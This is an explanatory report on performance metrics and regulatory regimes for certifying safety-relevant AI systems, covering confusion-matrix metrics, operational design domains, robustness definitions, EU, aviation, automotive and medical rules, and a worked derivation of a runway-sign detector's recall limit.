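# Performance Metrics for Certifying Safety-Relevant AI Systems, and What They Show About Robustness

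## What is certified, what is measured and what robustness means

An authority or independent body certifies an AI system when it decides, based on evidence, that the system meets stated requirements for a stated use. Certification matters most for safety-relevant systems, whose wrong output can contribute to injury, death or serious damage. Examples include a taxiing aircraft's runway-sign detector, a car's pedestrian detector, software that looks for tumours on scans and a language-model agent that controls equipment. All of these systems make mistakes, so the evidence has to show that the mistakes are rare enough under the conditions of use. Much of that evidence consists of performance metrics, which are numbers that testers compute from a system's outputs on test cases.

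### Certificates and rankings

*Conformity assessment*, a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes testing as determining an object's characteristics, and certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A test produces a number, but certification also needs a requirement to compare that number with and a statement of where the requirement applies. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) therefore looks for evidence that an AI-based system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain.

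Machine learning fits badly into older certification practice. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, reviewed 217 papers and concluded that no certification method for machine-learning software existed at that time. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, and assessors can check those rules against a specification. A learning algorithm derives its rules from training data, so the specification must also cover the data and the learning process. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that nobody can find and fix the place in a neural network where it mistook a cat for a dog. A single wrong answer also does not show that the network is defective, since a user may be content with one error in 10,000. Assessors can instead judge the error rate over many representative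 cases.

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure, also produces a rate, and developers use benchmarks to rank systems. A ranking is relative, so the best of ten detectors can still be too weak for the job. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds that many benchmarks consist of difficult tasks chosen to expose weaknesses. This is sensible for finding faults, but the share of hard tasks that a system fails is not the share of ordinary tasks that it will fail in service. Zhao calls the search for faults "debug testing" and the estimation of future failure "acceptance testing". In Zhao's example of an acceptance criterion, which uses an invented threshold, a version of a customer-support model is accepted for particular customers, and for one billing dispute at a time, only if the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%,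 with 95% confidence. The criterion specifies the users, the unit, the severity and the strength of evidence, which a ranking does not. It still concerns only reliability, and a separate hazard analysis is needed to determine whether a failure harms anyone.

### Five metrics from one table

*Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the example of a neural network that classifies road signs so that a car can switch its automatic control on or off. Of 480 construction signs in the test, the network recognises 470 and misses 10. This report also assumes that the test includes 9,520 images without a construction sign, and that the network wrongly reports a construction sign in 30 of them.

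| | Network reports a construction sign | Network reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Sign present (480 images) | 470 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| No sign present (9,520 images) | 30 false positives | 9,490 true negatives |

A table of this kind is a confusion matrix, and the basic metrics are fractions of its cells:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct: (470 + 9,490) / 10,000 = 99.6%.
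- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of real signs that the network detects: 470 / 480 = 97.9%.
- The miss rate is one minus recall: 10 / 480 = 2.1%.
- Specificity is the share of sign-free images that the network correctly leaves alone: 9,490 / 9,520 = 99.7%.
- Precision is the share of the network's reports that are correct: 470 / 500 = 94%.

Most confusion starts because accuracy and recall have different denominators. A network that never reported a construction sign would have an accuracy of 95.2% on this test, because 95.2% of the images contain none, but its recall would be zero.

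### An average is a weighted sum

The accuracy of 99.6% can be rebuilt from two of the other figures. Signs appear in 4.8% of the images, where the network is right 97.9% of the time; the remaining 95.2% show no sign, and there it is right 99.7% of the time. Multiply each pair, add the products, and the result is 99.6% again. Every average over test cases has this structure. Divide the use of a system into *m* situations that do not overlap. Let $p_i$ be the share of cases that fall into situation *i*, and $e_i$ the error rate in that situation. The overall error rate is then

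$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\, e_i$$

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the formula to very small cells of the input space, so that in the limit each situation is a single input. A system that always gives the same output for the same input either fails on it or does not, so $e_i$ is 1 or 0, and the overall error rate is the total probability of the inputs on which the system fails.

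The overall error rate depends on how common each condition is and how often the system errs in it. Suppose a detector errs in 0.1% of cases in clear weather and 30% in fog, and fog makes up 1% of use. Its overall error rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 0.4%, so its accuracy is 99.6% despite the frequent errors in fog. Where fog makes up 10% of use, the overall error rate rises to 3.1% with no change to the software. If fog stays at 1% of use but a worse camera doubles the error rate in fog to 60%, the overall rate rises only to 0.7%.

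Test designers can produce the same effect without noticing. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and two testers who each pick 1,000 pictures. The first picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%, while the second picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. The results differ because the testers gave different weights to the same two error rates. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, and in that mix the accuracy is 90.7%.

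A language model's measured reliability also depends on the assumed mix of inputs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) varied only the assumed mix of two reading-comprehension test sets. Zhao reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set and 55.2% on the other. Its plain weighted average therefore falls from about 87% to 59% as the share of the harder set grows from a tenth to nine tenths. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a much steadier result across the same mixes. The mixes were not taken from records of real use, but the comparison shows that a wrong guess about the mix matters less when a system's error rates are more even.

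The weights also explain why a count of known faults is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

### Where, how often and per what

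The starting point for setting the weights is the operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions under which a system should work. The term comes from the car industry, where it covers conditions such as weather, geography, time of day and type of road. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, adapts it to aviation, describing an ODD by its parameters, their ranges and, where relevant, how often the values occur. One example is a component for takeoff, with speeds from zero to 0.4 times the speed of sound and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Because takeoff data from below sea level is lacking, the paper restricts the learned model inside the component to altitudes of zero and higher. It also notes that heavy cargo aircraft can exceed the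 domain's speed limit during takeoff, so the written domain would not match the real one if such aircraft used the component.

The ODD defines which kinds of input may occur, while the operating distribution, which reliability engineers call the operational profile, is how often each kind occurs in real use. A test can cover an ODD completely and still misrepresent this distribution. For example, combinatorial testing, an established method for ordinary software, selects about equally many cases of every combination of features. In Wiesbrock's example, long-snouted cats would therefore appear as often as short-snouted ones. Such a test has good coverage, but its average score doesn't weight the cases by how often they occur in real use.

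An error rate also needs a unit, here a demand, meaning one occasion on which the system must act correctly. A car approaching a construction sign may capture dozens of images of it, but the encounter is one demand, and a network that misses the sign in half of the images may still meet that demand. What counts as one demand depends on the service. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) counts each complete input to a workflow of several language-model agents as one demand. For the customer-support model above, a demand is a whole conversation.

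The simplest statistics assume that test cases are independent and identically distributed. Identically distributed means that every case comes from the same distribution, which must be the operating distribution if the claim is about service. Independent means that the outcome of one case does not help predict the next. If both assumptions hold, the software is fixed and the reference answers are correct, tests behave like tosses of a biased coin, and the share of failures estimates the probability of failure on the next demand. Real test sets often violate both assumptions. Zhao and colleagues observe that developers usually collect balanced data so that the model learns every class well, but balanced data do not follow the operating distribution. Neighbouring miles of a test drive share road, weather and traffic, so 2,000 dependent observations can hold far less information than 2,000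 independent ones.

Even a representative test describes the distribution of its own time and place. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution in the test and the one in use; *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as any change in the joint probabilities of inputs and correct answers. The literature separates three kinds:

- In covariate shift the mix of inputs changes while the correct answer for any given input stays as likely as before, as when a car moves to a foggier region.
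- In prior probability shift the share of each class changes while the members of each class look the same, as in the step from one of Wiesbrock's testers to the other.
- In concept shift the relation between input and correct answer changes, as when an authority gives an existing sign a new meaning.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that covariate shift and prior probability shift are comparatively easy to treat mathematically, because one part of the relation between inputs and answers stays fixed. In general, concept shift leaves no such part fixed.

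### Three claims under one name

Engineers say "robust" when they mean at least three different things, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

Robustness often means stability under small changes to an input. A tester alters an image's pixels slightly and checks whether the output stays the same. The result can be a yes or no (whether any alteration within a set distance changes the output) or a probability (how likely a random alteration is to change it). Zhao and colleagues remark that a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly stable, so they only give credit for an output that is both constant and correct. For language models, the small change may be to the prompt's layout. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same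 meaning. This figure does not measure how often users would meet a failure, which depends on the formats they use.

Robustness can also mean performance under changed conditions, such as a different hospital, camera or country. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers tested the network against six kinds of adversarial attack, which are deliberate manipulations meant to mislead it. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained the network on chest radiographs from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both groups assessed robustness by comparing the same metric before and after the change, but a network that withstands every attack could still perform badly on patients from another country.

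The remaining claim concerns rare situations inside the ODD, with no altered inputs and no shift in conditions. Fog at dawn, for example, was always part of the written domain and the operating distribution, but it is so infrequent that it barely affects the average. Such situations need not lie at the limits of the domain. Kaakai and colleagues reserve the term "edge case" for data in which exactly one parameter takes an extreme value, but an unusual combination of ordinary values can be just as rare. According to the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a European catalogue of properties, a draft aviation standard covers rare situations like these under a separate term, "model correctness", which it defines as the ability to maintain performance under all nominal conditions within the ODD. The catalogue proposes accuracy as the metric, which is inadequate because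 accuracy is an average and can be high even when the model fails in some of those conditions.

The best-known official definition covers all three claims at once. ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, dates from July 2022, and its British edition is BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The TAID Working Group and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), which draws on the 2021 draft, both cite it for the idea that a robust system maintains its level of performance "under any circumstances". This is clear enough as a goal, but nobody can test it as a requirement. The set of circumstances has no limit, so no finite test covers it, and it has no distribution, so there is no failure rate to estimate. Every camera system would fail the requirement if it were taken literally, because "any circumstances" includes mud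 on the lens. The definition also doesn't specify which metric expresses the level of performance, or how large a drop still counts as maintaining it.

Tamponi and colleagues propose asking "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and setting a tolerance that suits the risk. An ISO/IEC draft of a later standard on neural networks does part of this by defining stability as invariant output under "specified perturbations on input". For the road-sign network, a testable requirement might be that in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, recall for construction signs, counted per encounter, is at most one percentage point lower than in dry weather. An assessor can design a test for that requirement and can see that it does not cover snow.

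## What certification rules require to be measured

The rain requirement for the road-sign network specifies a condition, a metric, a unit of counting and a tolerance. Laws and official standards are rarely this specific. They mostly require developers to choose and justify their own metrics and limits, but they differ in how tightly they constrain that choice and in who checks it.

### The EU AI Act

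Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets performance requirements for high-risk systems, such as safety components in water and gas supply or software that ranks job applicants. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's life. The provider must also declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use.

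Article 15 contains no figures and no list of approved metrics. Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, without an independent body. Under Article 15 alone, a provider with results like those of the construction-sign network could declare an accuracy of 99.6% and leave out the miss rate of 2.1%. Article 13 makes this harder, because the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that can affect the declared accuracy and, where appropriate, report performance for particular groups of people.

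Robustness is a separate duty. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers may achieve this with backup systems. Recital 75 of the Act, which Spain's AI supervisory agency quotes in its robustness guideline (AESIA, 2025), gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when anomalies occur or when the system leaves predetermined boundaries. Stopping safely is different from maintaining performance when conditions change. A runway-sign detector that switches itself off in fog is resilient in the recital's sense, but the shutdown doesn't show how many signs it would miss if it kept running.

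None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Standards for the measurement itself

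The Act leaves the method of measurement to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding duty. The standard for accuracy and robustness will be prEN 18229-2, which AESIA listed as still under development in December 2025. Three months earlier, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) noted that no detailed scheme for assessing conformity existed.

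In the meantime, AESIA offers its guideline as practical help that is not legally binding. The guideline divides robustness into properties that a provider can test. Stability and sensitivity concern how far the output may vary when the input varies. Relevance concerns which inputs drive the output, and reachability concerns whether a system that acts step by step can arrive at a desired or forbidden state. These four properties also appear in ISO/IEC 24029-2, the 2023 standard on formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. This use of "sensitivity" differs from the usual one in medicine and most of machine learning, where the word means recall.

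One of the guideline's examples is a system that sorts complaints into true and false. The testers select equal numbers of both kinds, replace 5% of the words in each complaint at random, and check whether the classification stays the same. Real complaints may not be evenly split, so the share of classifications that change in the test may differ from the share users would see. AESIA points out that a guarantee from such a test is local, meaning it holds only for the tested examples and their close variants.

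Among international standards, ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, describes how to measure and report the performance of classifiers, with metrics such as those in the confusion matrix. Its successor, ISO/IEC 4213, extends the approach to other tasks such as regression, in which a model predicts a quantity. In the ISO/IEC 24029 series, a 2021 technical report gives an overview of robustness assessment, and Part 2 covers formal methods. These documents help different laboratories calculate metrics in the same way, but they don't set a pass mark.

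### Aviation

The AI Act applies to aircraft indirectly, through aviation's own rules. In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Applicants can find the technical detail in EASA's Concept Paper, a guidance document for machine-learning products. EASA published Issue 02 of the paper in March 2024.

In the Concept Paper, EASA retains a strict development process for machine learning but also expects the applicant's metrics to yield an empirical probability for each failure mode that matters to the safety assessment. This departs from usual practice in aviation, where engineers assign failure rates only to hardware, which can fail at random. For software, they follow a strict development process and treat the remaining risk of an error as sufficiently small. A runway-sign detector, for example, can miss a sign,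 report one that does not exist, misread the text or place the sign on the wrong side of the taxiway. These failures have different consequences, so a single accuracy figure would not be enough. The limit for each probability comes from the aircraft's safety assessment, which requires more severe effects to be less likely. The paper prescribes no value for recall or any other metric.

Four of the paper's objectives define most of the evidence about the trained model:

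- LM-09 requires an "evaluation of the performance of the trained model based on the test data set". The applicant feeds the result back into the safety assessment and explains any change of metric.
- LM-12 requires verification of the model's stability, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD". The tests apply fluctuations such as sensor noise to ordinary and extreme cases.
- LM-13 requires "verification of the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions". The test cases include snow and fog within the ODD, data from outside the expected distribution, and adversarial inputs.
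- LM-14 requires the applicant to "verify the anticipated generalisation bounds using the test data set".

EASA separates stability, which concerns small input changes, from everything else that engineers call robustness. Objective LM-13 still combines rare conditions inside the domain with inputs from outside it, so an assessor given a single robustness score cannot tell which of the two the model handles well. The applicant must also repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the inference model, the version converted to run on the aircraft's own hardware, because conversion can change a model's behaviour.

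Generalisation is the hardest of these objectives to meet. A model usually performs better on its training data than on new data, and the difference is the generalisation gap, *G*. A generalisation bound is a statement that the gap is smaller than a tolerance ε with a probability of more than 1 − δ. One classical bound, which the Concept Paper cites, is

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

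where *N* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the model family can fit. The bound tightens with more data and loosens with more complex models. For a model family with a VC dimension of one million, ten million training examples and δ = 5%, the formula gives a gap of up to 55 percentage points, which is useless for a safety argument. Lowering the bound to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large neural networks are often too wide unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It therefore points to bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity and that applicants can compute during testing, provided that they have a large test set.

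In practice, developers who must bound the gap have to collect many test cases that played no part in development. The Concept Paper warns that a developer who changes the data or the training after a disappointing test may have to build a new, independent test set.

A large test set can still miss parts of the domain, so EASA adds rules on coverage. Objective DM-08 requires the test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", and LM-16 requires the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Suppose the sign detector's domain has ten parameters, such as visibility, sun angle and paint wear, each divided into four bands. There are 720 pairs of bands to cover, but more than a million full combinations. A test can cover every pair, including fog at dawn, without containing a worn sign in fog at dawn, which combines three parameters.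 LM-16 also sets no minimum number of cases per pair.

Researchers read these objectives as stricter than that. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) interprets them as requiring evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, for instance by dividing the parameter space into small boxes and examining each one. The paper describes this as a major engineering hurdle, since the number of boxes multiplies with every added parameter. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy the objectives, because no finite test set can prove correct behaviour across a large input space. Formal verification, the obvious alternative, uses mathematical proof instead of samples, but EASA calls it only a promising means of compliance and notes that current methods appear to work only locally.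 On the strict reading, the objectives require more than any method delivers for a large vision network.

This partly explains why EASA limits what it will accept. Aviation grades software and hardware by assurance levels, from A, for items whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E. EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts contain no items at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data carry no correct answers, the highest level allowed is D. If the hazard analysis placed the runway-sign detector at level B, EASA would not accept it for now, however high its measured recall.

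EASA is still preparing its binding rules. The 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers systems that assist or cooperate with people and includes both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency's responses were still pending. A second proposal will connect the general framework to the existing rules for each aviation domain, according to the agency, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

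In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI, and advanced automation that runs with no person present. The draft also renumbers the objectives, so applicants will have to update their references. For example, the objective on the stability of learning algorithms changes from LM-11 to SU-LM-05, according to a comparison in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026).

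Industry is writing a parallel standard on development and assurance, called ED-324 by the European body EUROCAE and ARP6983 by the American body SAE International. The 2025 draft covered only supervised learning in models that stop learning before they enter service, up to assurance level C, the same ceiling as in the Concept Paper. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments until mid-September of that year, and the committee's slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee missed that target, and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft. The new target is 31 December 2026, with the supporting information and use cases planned for June 2027.

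### Road vehicles and medical devices

Car makers work with safety standards that regulate how they argue that a system is safe more than what scores it must reach. Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800, for example, sets a minimum recall for a pedestrian detector. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, as when a camera works as designed but the software fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. The manufacturer must define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and validation targets that show whether the system meets them. It must also search for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness of the system into dangerous behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts this approach to AI components. It covers safety requirements for the model, data set quality and the assurance argument, which is the reasoned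 case that the evidence supports the safety claim.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires the system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It uses a model of a competent human driver to decide which collisions are preventable. In one version, the modelled driver reacts after 0.75 seconds and then brakes at up to 0.774 g. If that driver would have avoided the crash, the system must avoid it too. This requirement applies to the whole vehicle in a given scenario, so engineers still have to work out how reliable the perception software must be. In January 2026, the UN's working party on automated vehicles approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving systems and submitted it for adoption. The draft relies on a safety case from the manufacturer, audits, tests and monitoring in use.

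Medical regulators are more specific about how developers should report performance. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which recommends that manufacturers report metrics suited to the device, with confidence intervals, on test data independent of the development data. It also recommends separate results for relevant subgroups, such as patients of different age, sex or ethnicity, and for different clinical sites and equipment. If a tumour detector had a recall of 95% overall but 80% in one group of patients, the manufacturer's application would then show both figures. FDA guidance is not binding, and the draft sets no universal minimum for performance. Many devices reach the American market through a comparison with one already on sale, so the older device's performance is often the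 practical reference point. The subgroup results show how robust a device is to a change of hospital or scanner only for the sites and scanners in the test.

### TÜV Austria's scheme and the dispute over statistical tests

TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has been developing an audit catalogue since 2019 with machine-learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz, and its auditors have applied the criteria to several AI systems in production. The catalogue covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. Schweighofer and colleagues place "functional trustworthiness" at its centre. To establish it, a developer needs a statistically defined application domain, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and a statistical test on independent samples.

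A statistical definition of the domain must make random sampling possible, so a list of conditions is not enough. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, admit that no formula can describe every realistic input and its probability. They propose a written procedure for drawing one case at a time, clear enough that independent engineers would understand it in the same way. For the runway-sign detector, the procedure could be to choose a flight at random from a year's traffic at the approved airports, choose one sign at random on its taxi route, and record the approach with the specified camera. This procedure turns an ODD into an operating distribution and defines a demand as an encounter with a sign.

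The minimum performance then comes from a risk analysis. In ordinary engineering, the likelihood of a component failure is an input to the analysis. Nessler and colleagues reverse this for a learned model. The developer first determines the acceptable likelihood of each harmful error, which then becomes the target for the model.

For the test, the assessors draw new cases by the written procedure and calculate how confident they can be that the system meets the target. No information about these cases may influence development, either through the training data or through what the engineers know. Nessler and colleagues therefore reject a fixed official test set for certification, however carefully it is assembled, because its contents would sooner or later influence training and inflate the measured performance. Schweighofer and colleagues list such leakage among the common faults they found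 when applying the catalogue, along with inadequate domain definitions, neglected biases and missing checks for drift in the data.

The scheme produces a claim that an outsider can check, which Article 15 does not guarantee. The scheme's weak point is the written procedure. If the procedure samples only daytime flights, the confidence statement is valid only for daytime flights, and more testing under the same procedure will not reveal the omission. Rare conditions such as fog also need their own minimums. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw more cases from critical regions, as long as they correct the calculation for the changed weights.

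In 2023 the same authors, Nessler and colleagues, used this scheme to criticize the draft AI Act. They argued that nobody can predict analytically what a deep network has learned, and that it may fail on an input that lies among several on which it works. Any claim about its quality must therefore be statistical, like a claim about a drug's efficacy, and must rest on random samples from a defined domain. They thought the draft demanded a huge volume of documents but no testable level of quality. They also objected that calling a test set "sufficiently representative" is meaningless unless it is drawn at random after training, and that even representative training data would not guarantee a fair model. They warned that a conformity procedure without such a random test would create an illusion of trust.

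According to Nessler and colleagues, both the draft and the European standards committees had settled on the view that real functional guarantees are unrealistic and too complex. Nessler and colleagues oppose this view, and their summary probably makes it sound simpler than it was. There are good reasons for some caution about requiring such guarantees. The same law covers recruitment software and water supply, so it can hardly prescribe a single error rate, and the critics themselves expect many applications to need a very large number of test samples. The critics also have an interest in the outcome, as one of them was responsible for AI services at TÜV Austria, which sells audits of this kind.

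Even so, the difficulty of guaranteeing correct behaviour on every input is no reason not to measure an error rate on a random sample. The adopted Act requires thresholds defined in advance, which resembles the critics' second element, though the provider chooses the values. It still does not require random sampling or a minimum level of confidence, so a provider can set a demanding threshold and then test against cases it picked by hand. The strength of the evidence will depend more on whether the harmonised standard adds these requirements than on the wording of Article 15.

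### The regimes compared

| Regime | What to measure | Who sets the limit | Robustness | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, with declared levels and metrics | Provider | Separate duty of resilience to errors and faults | In force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Probability of each relevant failure mode; generalisation gap | Applicant, from the aircraft's safety assessment | Stability across the ODD; tests in adverse conditions | Guidance; binding rules and ED-324 still in draft |
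| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Remaining risk from the system's weaknesses | Manufacturer | Search for triggering conditions | Published in 2022 and 2024 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Avoidance of preventable collisions | The regulation, through a model driver | Tests across driving scenarios | In force; broader regulation drafted |
| FDA draft guidance | Suitable metrics with confidence intervals, also by subgroup | Manufacturer, subject to FDA review | Results by site, equipment and patient group | Draft issued in January 2025 |
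| ISO/IEC TS 4213 and 24029 series | Classification metrics; robustness properties | Nobody | Methods without pass marks | First parts published from 2021 to 2023 |
| TÜV Austria | Risk-based metrics on independent random samples | Developer, from the risk analysis | A further subject of the audit | Private scheme in use |

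## Deriving the metric and its limit from the hazard

Most of these regimes leave the limit to the developer, who must then justify it. If a developer requires a runway-sign detector to have a recall of 90%, an assessor will want to know why 85% would be too low, or why 95% isn't necessary. Recall alone can't answer this, because it doesn't measure what happens to the aircraft when the detector misses a sign. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) conclude that analysing a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical aircraft. They want developers to connect the model's accuracy, robustness and data with the hazards of the whole system.

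*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) considers a system that uses a neural network to warn pilots about no-entry signs. It starts from a safety objective, the highest acceptable probability of a harmful failure, and derives the recall that the network must reach in testing. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) assessed an earlier version of the system and arrived at a looser limit.

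### From severity to a safety objective

The system is meant to stop an aircraft from taxiing into a prohibited area, such as a one-way taxiway or a road that crosses the airfield. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for a no-entry sign. A simple program then combines the results from several images to determine whether to confirm a sign. If it confirms one, the cockpit shows an alert. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out of the analysis.

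Engineers must first decide how serious a failure of the alert would be. In Pai's example, the pilots look for signs themselves and slow down near restricted areas, so the alert is a backup for when they are distracted. The assessment therefore classes its failure as minor, a category in aviation that covers effects such as slightly reduced safety margins or slightly more work for the crew. FAA guidance allows a failure of this severity with an average probability of 0.001 per flight hour, or once in 1,000 hours.

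This classification depends on what the aircraft does with the network's output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes three versions of a similar detector, and slides from TUM, the Technical University of Munich, assign them different assurance levels. A version that only shows signs to a pilot in full charge is at level D, for minor failures. A version that can also trigger an emergency stop is at level C, for major failures. A version that supports taxiing without a pilot is at level A or B, for catastrophic or hazardous failures. Although all three use the same type of network, a recall that is adequate for one can be far too low for another. Pai's example is at the low end of the scale. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, both the FAA and EASA want to begin there.

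The lenient objective also assumes that pilots keep looking for signs. If they came to rely on the alert, missed signs would lead to incursions more often, and 0.001 per hour might no longer be strict enough.

### Dividing the objective among the parts

The figure of 0.001 per hour applies to the whole alert, and the neural network is only one of the parts that can make it fail. Engineers divide the objective among these parts with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and branches down to the failures that can cause it. The failures' small probabilities roughly add up when any one of them is enough to cause the event, and multiply when the failures are independent and must all occur together.

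Pai's system has a single channel, so a failure of the sign detector, the braking controller or the cockpit warning system disables the alert. Each part therefore gets only a share of the total allowable failure rate. Pai regards this as a cautious starting point, because an architecture with a backup would allow each part to fail more often.

Dmitriev and colleagues assumed that an average flight lasts four hours, so an objective of 0.001 per hour amounts to 0.004 per flight. They allowed a tenth of that, 0.0004, for missed signs. They also assumed that the aircraft meets two no-entry signs per flight, so they halved the allowance to 0.0002 per sign.

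Pai keeps the figure of 0.0002 but calls it a limit "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others. The difference matters because a flight contains two signs on average. If the system misses each sign with a probability of 0.0002, the total is the original 0.0004 per flight. If 0.0002 were the limit for the whole flight, each sign would be allowed only 0.0001. The division by two makes sense only if a "taxi operation" is an encounter with one sign, and the rest of the derivation also deals with a single sign.

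Putting a neural network into a fault tree departs from the practice of assigning failure rates only to hardware. Pai justifies this on the grounds that the images arrive with certain frequencies, so the network's wrong answers have a frequency too.

### From one sign to twelve images

Pai's aircraft taxies at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and detection begins at most 85 metres from the sign. A pilot takes 3 seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers about 46 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. That leaves the system about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign. Pai adopts a window of 12 images from the earlier study, which over 1.2 seconds would be about ten images a second.

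The program confirms a sign if the network has detected it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It misses the sign if the network has failed in 7 or more. Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent and equally likely in every image, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of missing the sign altogether is

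$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The product of the two powers is the probability of one particular pattern with *i* misses, such as misses in the first seven images and detections in the last five. The binomial coefficient counts the patterns with that many misses, and the sum runs over every number of misses that makes the vote fail.

The result reaches the limit of 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124, so this is the highest miss rate that Pai allows in service. For the test, Pai sets a stricter maximum of 0.1, which means a recall of at least 0.9. Pai also uses the gap between the two values to calculate how much test data is necessary.

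The stricter value is easy to check. There are 792 ways to have exactly seven misses in 12 images, so the probability of exactly seven is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. The terms for eight or more misses add about 0.000003, so the vote fails in about 0.00005 of encounters, a quarter of the limit.

The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the number of detections that the vote requires. Pai considers thresholds of five to seven. The same formula gives the limits for these and for three other rules:

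| Detections needed in 12 images | Highest miss rate per image for a limit of 0.0002 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.124 |
| 7 | 0.083 |
| 12 | 0.00002 |
| No vote, a single image | 0.0002 |

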